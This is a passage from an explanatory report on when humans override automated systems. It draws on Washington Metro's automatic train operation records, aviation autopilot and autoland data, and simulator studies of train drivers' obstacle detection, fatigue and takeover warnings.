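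WMSC reviewed all 42 red-signal overruns since January 2021 to see whether ATO could have prevented each one. It ruled out 23 because they occurred in rail yards or involved maintenance vehicles, neither of which uses ATO. Another 13 happened on the main line when operators had to drive by hand, such as during single-tracking, when trains in both directions share one track. That left six overruns, or 14% of the total, that ATO could have prevented.

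Some of the 42 had causes that would have led to the same result with an automatic train. Near King Street station in June 2024, maintenance staff were testing signalling equipment with the wrong setup, and the equipment gave an approaching train permission to travel at 55 mph past a red signal. An alert operator could have stopped, but this one passed the signal and then reported it. ATO follows the permitted speed and does not detect signals, so it would presumably have passed the signal too, without reporting it.

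The record since then fits WMSC's analysis. WMATA reported in June 2026 that no train in ATO had passed a red signal since ATO began covering the whole system a year earlier. But the six preventable events occurred over more than four years, or about 1.4 a year. At that rate, about one year in four would have no such events even under manual operation.

Red-signal overruns have not clearly fallen. There were 14 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, according to WMSC's *Red Signal Overrun at West Falls Church Rail Yard* (2026), and seven of the 2025 overruns were in yards. WMSC's *Rail Vehicle Operators Entering Stop-and-Proceed Mode Inspection* (2026) counted 11 in the first half of 2026, against 12 in all of 2025 by its slightly different count. The commission calls the new rate "statistically higher", which is too strong. With so few events, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about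 11% of the time if the rate had not changed. Still, there is no sign that ATO has made the railway as a whole much less prone to overruns, because most of them happen in work that people still do by hand.

### What Washington's operators have to do

Operators must take over in situations ATO cannot handle well, such as single-tracking, a signal failure at a junction, and severe weather, when slippery rails make stopping distances harder to predict. The GW Hatchet's *metro expands weekend hours automatic train operation* (2025) also lists track work. In June 2026, WMATA still said its ATO needed further development to handle weather.

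Most of these takeovers are planned, which makes them easier than the emergencies Bainbridge had in mind. The operator knows the train is about to enter a single-track section and switches to manual before it gets there. WMSC checked five trains that passed through such a section one August morning, and all five operators had switched in time (*Single Tracking Automatic Train Operation Inspection*, 2025).

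Operators also have to judge whether an automatic train is about to miss its stopping point, and they can press an "ATO stop" button if they think it is. Another button, "cancel station stop", makes the train skip its programmed stop. When overruns jumped in December 2024, WMATA investigated and suspected operators' use of both buttons as a cause. Some of the failures recorded under automatic operation may therefore have begun with an operator interfering.

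WMATA responded with tighter rules on 31 December. Operators were to press "ATO stop" only if the train had lost its programmed stop or was travelling faster than 20 mph at the 150-foot marker, and they were not to press "cancel station stop". In March 2025, WMATA began disabling the "cancel station stop" button because it had decided that this override did more harm than good.

The 20 mph rule leaves the operator little time to act, so the operator has to be watching the speed as the train passes the marker. If the marker is 150 feet from the stopping point, a train at 20 mph has to brake at about 0.9 m/s² to stop there. If the operator takes 2 seconds to act and the train does not slow in the meantime, it has to brake at about 1.4 m/s², which is near the limit of a typical metro train's ordinary brakes.

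WMSC's *Automatic Train Operation (ATO) Training Verification Inspection* (2025) describes an unannounced visit in February to a class of eight students and two instructors. The inspector found that the slides included the new rules and that everyone had received, understood and signed the directive. This is good evidence that WMATA was teaching the rules, but it does not show how well operators follow them after months of watching trains stop correctly.

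### An operator who took over without permission

Metrorail's signalling sends each train a "speed command", the highest speed at which it may travel. If the command drops to zero, the train brakes to a stop. The operator can then move it by entering a code for "stop-and-proceed" mode, which limits the train to 15 mph. The operator must first get permission from a controller, who checks that the track ahead is clear. This mode allows a stranded train to move when the signalling fails, but it also removes much of the protection against hitting the train in front.

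WMSC's *Improper Vehicle Movement* (2026) gives a second-by-second account of an incident on 28 March 2025, when an operator used the mode without asking. A Red Line train was approaching Union Station in ATO, several minutes early. A controller, working alone while a colleague took a break, wanted to slow the train but could not reach the operator by radio. The controller instead cancelled a signal ahead, which removed the train's speed commands. The train stopped just short of the station.

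Eleven seconds later, the operator switched from ATO to manual, then entered the code and set off without checking whether there was a train ahead. The train covered 666 feet before its speed commands returned. The operator, who was on the last trip of the shift, knew the rule but told investigators about becoming impatient while waiting for a clear radio channel.

The train stopped because the controller had removed its permission to move, not because the automation had failed. The operator mistook this for an obstacle to work around. In the override model, this is a mistaken override on a journey with no dangerous error, and it created a risk of collision. The controller had also contributed to the mistake. Cancelling the signal was not standard practice, and nobody had trained the controller to use other tools, such as holding a train at a station with its doors open.

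It was not the only such event. WMSC inspectors examined seven uses of stop-and-proceed mode over two days in June 2026 and found one operator who had not asked for permission. They did so because the same mistake appeared to have contributed to a red-signal overrun that March. The rule depends on operators being able to reach a controller quickly, but WMSC (2026) found in its annual report that Metrorail had neither a reliable radio system nor enough controllers.

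Operators have also left ATO on when they should have turned it off. In March 2024, before WMATA restored ATO, one operator ran an empty train through seven stations in the prohibited mode.

### How the driver's job changes

*ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, by Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) for Europe's Rail, describes the change from driving to supervising in more detail. A researcher rode with drivers of a passenger train on the Iron Ore Line in northern Sweden and recorded what they did at GoA1. The team then used other research to work out how each task would change at GoA2.

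| Task | Driver at GoA1 | Expected at GoA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Holding speed | Accelerates to an upper limit, coasts down to a lower one, then accelerates again | ATO works out and follows an energy-saving speed profile |
| Running late | Makes up time where it is safe | ATO recalculates the profile |
| Slippery rails | Accelerates gently and brakes early | ATO limits the braking force |
| Closing doors | Shares the job with an attendant | Closes them alone |
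| Obstacle on the line | Brakes and calls the controller | Has to notice it while supervising, override ATO, brake and call |

ATO takes over the tasks that kept drivers busy, leaving them with those that come up rarely. Dressler and colleagues expect drivers to make fewer but more consequential decisions, and to risk boredom, slower reactions and loss of skill. They also warn of mode confusion if the display does not make clear whether ATO is driving. If ATO fails or the train reaches a zone where it may not be used, the driver has to take over or the train will make an emergency stop.

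Much of the driver's job stays the same because ATO does not cover it. Before a trip, Swedish drivers test the brakes and walk the length of the train looking for leaks and loose equipment. In winter, they may have to get out and clear snow and ice from a set of points.

The GoA1 half of the comparison is solid because the drivers checked the description of their work. The GoA2 half is a forecast, since nobody on the project observed a GoA2 driver on this line, and the team says that experts or field observation still need to confirm the expected risks. Washington's record offers only limited support. Its operators have made mistakes about when to use ATO, but the operator at Union Station knew which mode the train was in.

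London Underground has used ATO since the Victoria line opened in 1968. To limit skill fade, it has drivers on automatic lines make some ordinary passenger trips by hand, with ATP still enforcing the speed limits. This is close to what Bainbridge suggested. Washington's operators get some practice in yards and during bad weather or track work, so they drive by hand mostly when conditions are difficult. London's approach also gives drivers routine practice, but makes running slightly less consistent.

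### Trains with no driver

GoA4 trains have no driver in the cab to override them, but staff elsewhere on the railway can still intervene. When something goes wrong, control-room staff can check cameras, hold other trains, cut power to the track and send someone to the scene. Many operators also keep roving staff on trains and in stations so that help is nearby.

Getting people out of a stranded train is the hardest part. John Samuelsen, president of the Transport Workers Union, told McMurray that without staff aboard, passengers would have to evacuate themselves, "a disaster in a system which runs on a third rail". His members' jobs are at stake, but the problem is real. Vancouver's driverless SkyTrain broke down across much of its network twice in one week in July 2014, and passengers in stranded trains forced the doors open and walked along the track. An attendant could not have got the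 trains moving, but might have persuaded people to stay inside until the power was off and the route was safe. This is one reason some automated railways, including London's Docklands Light Railway, still put staff aboard every train.

Japan uses an arrangement between GoA2 and GoA3, known there as GoA2.5. Since March 2024, JR Kyushu has run automatic trains on the Kashii Line in Fukuoka with an attendant in the front cab who does not need a driver's licence. The attendant can make an emergency stop and lead an evacuation. The line has level crossings, so it still benefits from someone looking ahead. In the override model, a human emergency stop is worth keeping even when the automation is very good.

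In April 2026, the board of WMATA, Washington's transit authority, backed a plan costing nearly $1 billion that could let Red Line trains run with nobody in the cab from 2033. Much of the plan concerns infrastructure, including barriers to keep passengers off the tracks. WMATA's chief executive says the authority will still need workers to respond to emergencies.

The safety record of GoA4 lines is good but limited. Honolulu's Skyline, which opened in 2023, has had no crash or injury associated with automation, according to its project director, Vance Tsuda. He argues that a fully automatic railway is safer than one that mixes automation with human decisions, because a person is more likely to overlook an open door and let the train leave. But this evidence covers only three years on one new line, and Tsuda is defending his own system.

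Longer records do not isolate the effect of automation, because driverless metros also tend to be newer than other metros, with fenced or elevated track, and many have platform doors. These doors prevent people from falling in front of trains whether or not there is a driver. The same problem arises when a line changes from drivers to GoA4. Paris converted Line 1 to driverless running by the end of 2012 and fitted platform doors as part of the same project, so a fall in injuries there could not be credited to the automation alone.

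GoA4's safety record also depends on which accidents are counted. In 2021, a train that a staff member was driving manually hit a passenger train on a driverless line in Kuala Lumpur. Excluding that collision would make GoA4 look safer, but driverless railways need people to move failed trains, and the danger of that work is part of the risk of running them.

### Rescues and near misses that nobody counts

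None of these records can be used to estimate *d*, the chance in the override model that a person will rescue a failing train, because nobody can observe what would have happened if an operator had not pressed "ATO stop". The same problem arises with pilots' interventions. WMATA's figures measure the combined performance of ATO and the person watching it. ATO on its own would do worse than 99.97% if operators are catching many bad stops, and might do better if they are pressing the button too often.

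Trains record speed and position data that could be used to estimate where each one would have stopped, but WMATA has published no such estimates. There may be too few cases of operators braking for rarer dangers, such as a person they see on the track, to learn much from, and a driverless line has no such cases.

Mistakes by people are also easy to miss. Control-room staff knew about the Union Station takeover within minutes, but the official responsible for reporting it learned of it only about three hours later, after a safety director asked whether something had happened. In July 2024, WMSC staff listening to Metrorail's radio noticed a possible red-signal overrun before the control room identified it. If they had not been listening, it might have been left out of the count of 42. Some of the manual errors that ATO is supposed to reduce were probably never recorded, which would make manual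 driving look safer than it was.

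## Operating records from aviation

An airliner's flight recorder logs whether the autopilot is on, so anyone with the data can measure how much of a flight the pilots fly by hand, but the recorder does not log why a pilot took over.

### Minutes flown by hand

In *How long do pilots really spend on autopilot?*, David Barry of Cranfield University (2018) analysed a year of data from a fleet of Airbus A319s. The data covered about 14,000 flights, most of them short, with an average of just under 72 minutes in the air. On nearly 80% of the flights, the pilots flew by hand for only about four minutes in total after take-off and before landing. On 95%, they did so for less than seven minutes and 20 seconds. The rest included training flights, flights with a technical problem, and some on which the crew may have been practising.

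Four minutes is less than 6% of a 72-minute flight and would be less than 1% of a ten-hour one. The FAA has estimated that crews use automation for 90% of flight time, according to *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, a review that Congress requested.

The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, surveyed 5,650 pilots for its *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills Report* (2020). It asked when they switch the autopilot on and off, though about a third skipped the questions on hand flying. Airlines generally allowed the autopilot from about 400 or 500 feet after take-off, but many pilots waited until between 5,000 and 10,000 feet. On the approach, most disconnected it at about 1,000 feet, which leaves around 80 seconds of hand flying before touchdown at a typical rate of descent.

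The European Commission's *Few aeroplanes land automatically but new systems could make this the norm* estimates that about 1% of commercial flights land automatically. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts 33.1 million departures in 2025, so 1% would be about 330,000 automatic landings a year. Even if none failed, a year's record would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 110,000. Regulators trust automatic landing systems mainly because of their design.

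According to The Air Current, the standards for automatic landings in the worst visibility require two or three each of the autopilots, radar altimeters and navigation equipment. The runway needs an accurate instrument landing system, and controllers have to keep vehicles and other aircraft from distorting its beams by getting too close to the antennas. A manager at an avionics company told the European Commission that only 60% of the airports served by Airbus aircraft have such a system, and that not all of those systems are good enough for autoland. Pilots land by hand in strong crosswinds because the limit for autoland is about 46 km/h, and lower for some aircraft types.

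### Accidents by phase of flight

Boeing's summary covers 31 fatal accidents involving large commercial jets from 2016 to 2025. The table compares the accidents in each phase of flight with the time an aircraft spends in that phase during a 90-minute flight.

| Phase | Share of flight time | Fatal accidents | Share of fatal accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing, loading, parked or under tow | n/a | 2 | 6% |
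| Take-off | 1% | 5 | 16% |
| Initial climb | 1% | 2 | 6% |
| Rest of climb | 14% | 3 | 10% |
| Cruise | 57% | 3 | 10% |
| Descent | 11% | 1 | 3% |
| Initial approach | 12% | 0 | 0% |
| Final approach | 3% | 4 | 13% |
| Landing | 1% | 11 | 35% |

Take-off, initial climb, final approach and landing together take up 6% of the flight but account for 22 of the 31 accidents. Their accident rate per minute is about 38 times that of the rest of the flight. Pilots mostly fly these phases by hand, but that does not show that hand flying causes the difference. Near the ground, an aircraft is slow and close to obstacles, and there is little time to correct a problem, whether a pilot or the autopilot is flying. A fair comparison would need automatic and manual landings in similar weather, but crews mostly choose autoland when the weather is bad.

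Boeing leaves out Air India Flight 171, which crashed shortly after take-off in June 2025, because the cause was still undetermined. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) also excludes the crash from its rates but reports 260 deaths, 241 of them aboard. Including the crash would raise the share of the decade's onboard deaths that occurred during take-off and initial climb from 17% to 32%.

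Less serious accidents give a better idea of everyday handling errors. Boeing lists 36 accidents in 2025. In ten of them, the tail struck the runway during landing, and no one was injured. The list does not record whether the autopilot was on, but pilots make about 99% of landings by hand, so they were probably flying by hand in most of these cases.

Airbus uses "fourth generation" for fly-by-wire jets with flight-envelope protection, a form of automation that overrides the pilot, starting with its own A320 in 1988. Over the past ten years, according to Airbus, these jets had 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, against 0.14 for the previous generation. Airbus has an interest in this comparison, and newer aircraft have other advantages. But since 1958, the fatal accident rate for loss of control in flight, which envelope protection is meant to prevent, has been 91% lower in the fourth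 generation than in the third, while the rate for running off the runway has been only 60% lower. This difference makes it more likely that envelope protection accounts for some of the improvement.

### Deciding whether to take off

During take-off, the crew have little time to make a decision they cannot reverse. Before each flight, they use the aircraft's weight, the runway, the wind and the temperature to calculate V1, the last speed at which they can choose to stop. If an engine fails just before V1 and they continue, the aircraft must be able to reach a height of 35 feet by the end of the distance available.

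Suppose an airliner accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, brakes at 3, and has a V1 of 72 metres per second (140 knots). It reaches V1 after 36 seconds and 1,296 metres, and needs another 864 metres to stop. Certification rules add a margin equal to two seconds' travel at V1, here 144 metres, for a total of 2,304 metres. If the runway is exactly that long and the crew keep accelerating for two seconds past V1 before they brake, the aircraft runs off the end at about 90 km/h.

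Airlines commonly tell crews to stop for almost any fault below 80 or 100 knots, but above that speed only for a few serious problems, such as an engine failure or a fire, or if the crew believes the aircraft cannot safely fly. In this example, the aircraft takes about ten seconds to accelerate from 100 knots to V1. In that time, the crew may have to tell a burst tyre from a failed engine, when both can cause a bang and a swing to one side, or a real fire from a faulty sensor. An engine failure before V1 is a reason to stop, but an aircraft with a burst tyre can usually still fly and may brake poorly. Designers suppress minor warnings during the fast part of the take-off run so that crews do not stop for trivial faults.

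The captain usually keeps a hand on the thrust levers until V1, then takes it away to guard against stopping too late. Stopping and continuing both carry some risk. Boeing's 2025 list includes a 737 that suffered substantial damage during a rejected take-off in Denver, and a cargo MD-11 that crashed in Louisville after an engine came off just after the nose had lifted.

Software could compare speed, thrust and remaining runway faster than a pilot, but it would have more trouble deciding whether an aircraft with an unfamiliar fault is fit to fly. Airlines also have less to gain from automating take-off than landing. In fog, a pilot who can see a short stretch of the centreline can still steer down the runway and take off, but may not be able to land by hand.

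### Automatic take-off

Controlling the aircraft during take-off is an old and largely solved problem. Barry recounts that in 1947 the captain of a US Air Force C-54 lined it up on a runway in Newfoundland and pressed a button, and nobody touched the controls again until it had landed in England.

Airbus later tried to replace radio beams with cameras and image-recognition software built with machine learning. In December 2019, an A350-1000 test aircraft made eight automatic take-offs at Toulouse with test pilots aboard. By the time the research project ended in mid-2020, the aircraft had also taxied and landed automatically, and Airbus had made more than 500 flights, mostly to collect video.

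IMBALS, a European research project, worked on a similar camera-based method for landing at airports without suitable beams. Its coordinator hoped the method would be in use by the later 2020s. The camera still needs a view of the runway, so a visible-light version would not help in fog.

The first automatic take-off system approved for an airliner does less. Its software controls how the aircraft raises its nose and begins to climb (*Embraer Auto Takeoff System first to receive regulatory approval*, Orient Aviation, 2026). *Embraer's Automatic Takeoff System Earns Brazilian Certification* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 30 November that Brazil's aviation authority had certified it for the E195-E2, a regional jet. Embraer says the system makes take-offs more consistent and lets airlines carry more from short runways such as London City's.

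Pilots still steer the E195-E2 along the runway during an automatic takeoff, according to Airways' *Embraer Wins Brazilian Approval for E195-E2 Automatic Takeoff*, so the headline of *World's first commercial airliner cleared for fully autonomous takeoff* (Szondy, 2026) overstates the approval. The system's main task, raising the nose, happens only at or after V1, once the time for deciding whether to stop has passed. American approval is a separate process, and *FAA Sets Rules for Embraer's Automatic Takeoff System* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in October the FAA proposed requirements for the automated rotation and the take-off performance.

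### Problems that crews put right

Boeing counts an event as an accident only if it kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft. If a pilot notices the autopilot turning the wrong way, disconnects it and carries on, the flight does not enter the accident statistics. The flight recorder would show that the pilot disconnected the autopilot, but the record would look the same if the pilot had only wanted to practice flying manually.

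Airlines put trained observers in the cockpit on ordinary flights to record what goes wrong and how the crew deals with it, and they promise not to use the notes against the pilots. A 2013 report on flight-deck automation by a joint FAA and industry working group drew on such observations. It is the usual source for the figure that crews handle an aircraft malfunction on about one normal flight in five. The group concluded that aviation depends on pilots routinely dealing with such risks, but it also found that some pilots relied too much on automation and were reluctant to intervene.

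One flight in five would be about 6.6 million flights in 2025, but most malfunctions are minor, so these flights cannot all be counted as prevented accidents. If one in 10,000 of them would have ended in an accident without the crew's response, pilots prevented about 660 accidents that year. If the fraction was one in a million, they prevented about seven. Nobody has measured the fraction, for the same reason that *d*, the chance of recovery, could not be estimated from Washington's metro records.

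The fraction also changes as automation takes over more of the response. In *Top-Level Automation* (Rosenkrans, 2012), Boeing's chief pilot for new aircraft says that if both engines fail on a 787, the autopilot stays on, powered by a small turbine that drops into the airstream, and the system automatically attempts to restart the engines. An Airbus test pilot at the same meeting was more cautious about a "big red button" that would recover an aircraft from any upset, because it would be very difficult to prove that it worked in every unusual case.

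David Woods, a researcher at Ohio State University, told the same meeting that pilots were a hidden source of resilience. In the mid-1990s, he and his colleagues had warned about skill fade, much as Bainbridge had, and recommended more practice with unusual, fast-developing problems. He thought the industry had still not taken this seriously.

### A crew that left the automation on

The first time Garmin's emergency autoland was used in a real emergency, the pilots could have overridden it but chose not to. On 20 December 2025, two pilots took off from Aspen, Colorado, in a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engined turboprop, to reposition it without passengers. As they climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin rapidly lost pressure. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said the pilots immediately put on oxygen masks (AIN, *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation*).

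The loss of pressure triggered an automatic descent. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* says that after such a descent, the system checks whether the pilot is responding and activates if it detects no input. If that is accurate, the pilots made no input that the system recognised, though both were conscious. Buffalo River says the equipment engaged "exactly as designed".

Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and flew towards it. A synthetic voice announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio and said that the aircraft would land in 19 minutes. The pilots could speak only on the emergency frequency, apparently because they could not change channel without cancelling Autoland. Another pilot heard a couple of calls from someone who seemed to be wearing an oxygen mask. The tower controller assumed that the King Air had no working radio, cleared it to land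 on any runway and held other traffic. The aircraft made a wide circle south-east of the airport and landed safely on the runway Autoland had announced. The next day, a crew flew it to Oklahoma City at 11,000 feet.

Buffalo River's chief executive said the pilots left the system on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the aircraft had lost pressure. The system was also "all-or-nothing", so they could not keep some functions and take over the rest. He said they watched it throughout and were ready to take control. Ryan reports in *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* that the operator called the decision to leave it on "conservative judgment".

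The approved flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. Buffalo River relied on the captain's legal authority to depart from any rule as far as an emergency requires. Garmin had persuaded regulators to accept lower reliability for Autoland than airliners need for automatic landing. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that when nobody can fly the aircraft, the chance of a good outcome is already "really quite low". In that case, even an imperfect system is a clear improvement. Two conscious pilots have a much better chance of landing safely themselves, so the same reliability may not be good enough when they are aboard.

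Autoland also lacks abilities that a crew might expect. It does not avoid other aircraft, check whether a runway is closed or change its route when a controller asks. It cannot abandon a landing and climb away, and The Air Current found no mention of that in the flight manual's description. If a vehicle had driven onto the runway at the last moment, the pilots would have had to notice it, disconnect the system and climb away by hand while close to the ground.

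A reader replying to Ryan's article argued that the crew should have taken over. The reader said the aircraft crossed the mountains at 18,000 feet for ten minutes without cabin pressure, although lower ground to the west would have allowed an earlier descent. This is one person's reading of the flight, but it points to a real difference in priorities, because conscious pilots can weigh a quick descent against a convenient airport. Turning the system off, however, would have given two people in oxygen masks more to do in icing cloud over high ground, and the safe landing does not show which choice carried less risk.

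The FAA opened an investigation and said it might lead to changes in training and procedures. Garmin, which designed the system mainly for passengers with no pilot to help them, said it was learning from the event. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* reports that more than 1,700 aircraft have the system, so other conscious crews may face the same choice.

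### Practice in flying by hand

The rules on practice specify manoeuvres more than time. A US airline pilot must have made three take-offs and three landings in the previous 90 days, in an aircraft or an approved simulator. Since March 2019, US airlines have also had to give pilots simulator training in slow flight by hand, flight with unreliable speed readings, and recovery from full stalls and other upsets. In these situations, the autopilot may disconnect or a pilot may have to disconnect it.

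How much pilots practise hand flying on ordinary flights depends heavily on the airline. IATA found that some airlines required full automation except for take-off and landing, while others encouraged pilots to disconnect it when conditions allowed. At some airlines, pilots avoided hand flying because they feared discipline if they strayed from the intended path or speed. There were also large differences between regions. In Europe, 943 pilots reported recent hand flying on approach, and 877 chose "during take-off and landing only". In the Middle East and North Africa, the figures were 406 and 938.

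Many pilots practise with some of the automation on. Of the pilots who answered IATA's survey, 44% never flew an approach with both the autopilot and the autothrottle off, and 53% never flew one with the flight director, a display that shows the pilot where to steer, off as well. Only 168 of 3,778 pilots had recently flown by hand in high-altitude cruise. Rules require automation above a certain height, where aircraft fly close together vertically. IATA also found that simulator sessions seldom covered that part of the flight, so a pilot whose autopilot fails there may have had almost no practice flying by hand at that height.

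Practising with passengers aboard can also add to the crew's workload. About 82% of respondents said that hand flying affected how the crew worked together, and many explained that it gave the monitoring pilot more to do and left less attention for other traffic and the radio. IATA therefore advised crews to agree beforehand when they would disconnect the automation and how they would restore it, taking account of weather, traffic and tiredness. It asked airlines to encourage regular practice, provide more simulator time for it, and use flight data to check pilots' handling without punishing them.

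The survey is good evidence of what pilots believe and what their employers allow, but measuring how well they fly takes simulator experiments.

### The end of a single-pilot exemption

A second pilot can catch both the first pilot's mistakes and the automation's. For more than 40 years, the FAA let some owners operate certain Cessna Citation 500-series business jets with one pilot, although its rules required two. It ended that policy in September 2026.

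According to the FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026), the agency certified some Citation jets under its rules for small aircraft, which allow one pilot if the jet has suitable equipment, and others under its stricter rules for transport aircraft, which require two. In 1984, it granted the first exemption allowing one pilot to fly jets in the second group, noting that no data specifically showed a loss of safety. Training companies later received exemptions that let them approve pilots to fly alone after special training and checks.

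A review that began in 2024 found that records were missing, examiners had falsified checks, and flight training had been done in a simple ground trainer, which broke the exemption's conditions. In one category of training company, 13 of the 14 exemption holders lost their exemption or could not renew it. Because the companies had no continuing role in the flights, a pilot might not know that an exemption had ended.

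The FAA also cited 18 years of accident data, in which single-pilot transport-category Citations had about twice the accident rate of single-pilot small-category Citations. AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026) reports a different comparison by the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, who said that single-pilot flights under the exemption had more than twice the accident record of two-pilot flights. Both groups in the published notice had one pilot, so it does not support his comparison or show what a second pilot adds. The FAA also calculated the rates per aircraft, not per hour flown, so heavier use could explain part of the gap, as could older aircraft or the poor training that the review had found. EASA's simulator study of reduced-crew airline operations tests the value of a second pilot more directly.

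The evidence that the exemption's conditions were broken is much stronger, and was probably reason enough to act. An exemption that depends on extra training gives little protection if examiners falsify the checks. Business aviation groups objected that the FAA had punished compliant pilots along with the rest. *Pilot Groups Seek 90-Day Pause on Citation Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reports that they asked the agency to delay the change and set up a joint working group. In October, Bedford agreed to keep talking and showed interest in an alternative used in some countries, where the regulator approves a modification to the aircraft for flying with one pilot.

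## Simulator experiments on taking over

In a simulator, researchers can give many people the same failure at the same point and watch what each does. They can also observe missed warnings and slow reactions, which operating records mostly leave out. But most of the experiments on trains and aircraft are small, and several test only one part of a takeover, such as noticing an obstacle or staying alert until something happens.

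### How quickly drivers notice an obstacle

In *Evaluating train drivers' performance to inform the development of automatic train operation*, Cogan, Bosch and colleagues (2025) tested 43 qualified train drivers, 18 in a simulator at the Technical University of Berlin and 25 in one at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). They drove without automation. Orange or brown cubes, 90 or 180 centimetres wide, appeared on or beside straight track about 800 metres ahead, and the drivers sounded the horn when they saw one. They did not have to brake or decide whether the object was dangerous.

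Average reaction times ranged from 1.1 seconds, for large orange cubes at 160 km/h, to 15.7 seconds, for small brown ones at 40 km/h. Size made the most difference. After allowing for the other conditions, drivers took 25% longer to react to brown cubes, which stood out less, and more than twice as long at 40 km/h as at 100 km/h.

The slow reactions at 40 km/h matter less than they seem to, because the train covers only 175 metres in 15.7 seconds and needs another 62 metres to stop if it brakes at 1 metre per second squared. A distant cube also grows slowly in the view from a slow train. At the same braking rate, a train at 160 km/h needs 988 metres to stop, so it hits the cube however quickly the driver reacts. It hits at about 79 km/h if the driver takes 1.1 seconds to react, and at about 102 km/h if the driver takes 4.8 seconds, the average for small brown cubes at 160 km/h.

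Drivers reacted much faster to the same object in the DLR simulator than in the Berlin one. At 100 km/h under PZB, a German protection system that checks trains at fixed points, they took 1.2 to 1.6 seconds to react to the 180-centimetre cube at DLR and 6.0 to 6.8 seconds in Berlin. At 800 metres, the cube looked about as wide in Berlin as a real object of that size would, but on DLR's screen it looked nearly twice as wide, like an object more than 3 metres across. DLR also put its cubes in the middle of the track, while Berlin put them up to 3 metres to one side. The fastest times in the study are therefore probably shorter than drivers' real reaction times.

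Cogan and Milius, in *Train Driver Visual Performance*, also found that size, contrast and speed affected reaction times. However, their 18 participants appear to be the Berlin half of the same experiment, so their paper does not independently confirm the finding.

### Human drivers as a benchmark for driverless trains

A public version of these data contains 711 measurements. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, want regulators to use it to set targets for camera systems that replace a driver's eyes. European rules let a company show that a new system is acceptable by comparing it with a similar one that is already safe enough, and Tagiew and Balaji argue that a human driver can serve as the comparison. Developers could then test against a specific target instead of a very low accident rate that no trial could confirm.

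The target depends heavily on where researchers measure human performance. The table gives some of the other evidence that Tagiew and Balaji collected.

| Object | Source | Typical distance at which people noticed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person in a safety jacket | German field experiments | 400 m |
| Person | German field experiments | 240 m |
| Person at night, with or without a jacket | German field experiments | Under 60 m |
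| Adult-sized target | Russian field experiments | 323 m |
| Fallen tree | Japanese accident statistics | 60 m |
| Fallen rock | Japanese accident statistics | 30 m |

In every simulator condition, drivers had on average more than 580 metres left when they reacted. A camera system held to that standard would have to detect obstacles from much further away than people do on a real line. The accident statistics instead understate how far away people detect obstacles, because a driver who sees a rock early enough to stop may never appear in them.

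The data also leave out how many cubes the drivers missed. A benchmark based only on reaction times could favour a system that responds quickly to most obstacles but fails to detect the rest. Tagiew and Balaji say researchers still need to work out the miss rate, from the raw recordings or from new experiments.

They also cite an analysis of accidents in an unnamed European region, which estimated that drivers can avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%) and 12% in all conditions. These figures are a rough guide to *d*, the chance of recovery in the override model, for obstacles on the track. If they are right, a driver watching an ordinary main line prevents only a minority of collisions, and even a mediocre camera system might do as well.

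### Tiredness while supervising a train

The drivers in the obstacle study were driving the train themselves, which may have helped keep them alert. *Countering Train Driver Fatigue in Automatic Train Operation* (Brandenburger, Wittkowski and Naumann, 2017) compared fatigue in manual and automated driving in a two-hour simulator study with 26 train drivers, using physiological measurements and the drivers' own ratings. Fatigue grew over the two hours, with no measurable difference between manual and automated driving.

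This is weak evidence that automation does not tire drivers. With 26 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, and two hours is much shorter than a working shift. It also measured fatigue rather than the ability to take over.

Brandenburger's later work suggests that the type of supervision matters. In an article for ERA, the European Union Agency for Railways, he summarises experiments from his 2021 doctoral thesis in which people supervising GoA3 or GoA4 trains had a more balanced workload and less fatigue than GoA2 drivers. They also seemed to react faster afterwards. He envisages a remote operator whom the train calls when it cannot handle a situation, whereas a GoA2 driver has to keep watching the track even when nothing happens.

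The article illustrates the effects with a schematic graph without scores, so readers cannot tell how large the effects were. A fatigue rating would also not measure how little a remote operator may know about a train when called to deal with it, perhaps a minute after dealing with a different one.

In *Multi-Sensor Vigilance Detection in Train Drivers*, Bosch, Hoyer and colleagues deliberately tired fourteen professional drivers. The drivers completed three automatic journeys at GoA2, during which they only had to sound the horn for objects on the track and respond to the dead man's handle, a device that checks whether the driver is still responsive. During the second journey, they also did a demanding memory task for 55 minutes.

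On the third journey, the drivers reacted more slowly, missed more reminders from the dead man's handle and felt sleepier than on the first. None of these differences was statistically significant, but with 14 drivers, only a large and consistent effect would have been. The only significant change was in heart-rate variability. Bosch and colleagues predicted that it would rise and reported that it fell, yet they wrote that every measure had changed as expected. Much of the drivers' tiredness came from mental effort, so the result may not apply to drivers who are tired from having nothing to do.

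### Responding to a takeover warning

In *Influence of Multi-Modal Warning Interface on Takeover Efficiency of Autonomous High-Speed Train*, Jing, Dai and colleagues (2022) had 48 people take over a simulated train running at 350 km/h. Most were students, none was a professional driver, and all had received a week of training. Each responded to nine warnings at three levels of urgency during a 20-minute run. For the most urgent level, one group of 12 received only visual warnings, while the other three groups also got a beep, a vibrating seat or both.

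People who got both the beep and the visual warning took over in 2.4 seconds on average, compared with 3.0 seconds for those who got only the visual warning. The vibrating seat brought no measurable improvement. At 350 km/h, a train travels about 55 metres in the time saved, which is small compared with the 3.7 kilometres that Jing and colleagues say a train needs to stop from 270 km/h.

Participants typically took 2.8 seconds to respond to the most urgent warning but less than 2 seconds for the others. The display for the most urgent warning contained the most graphics, and Jing and colleagues concluded that designers should simplify it.

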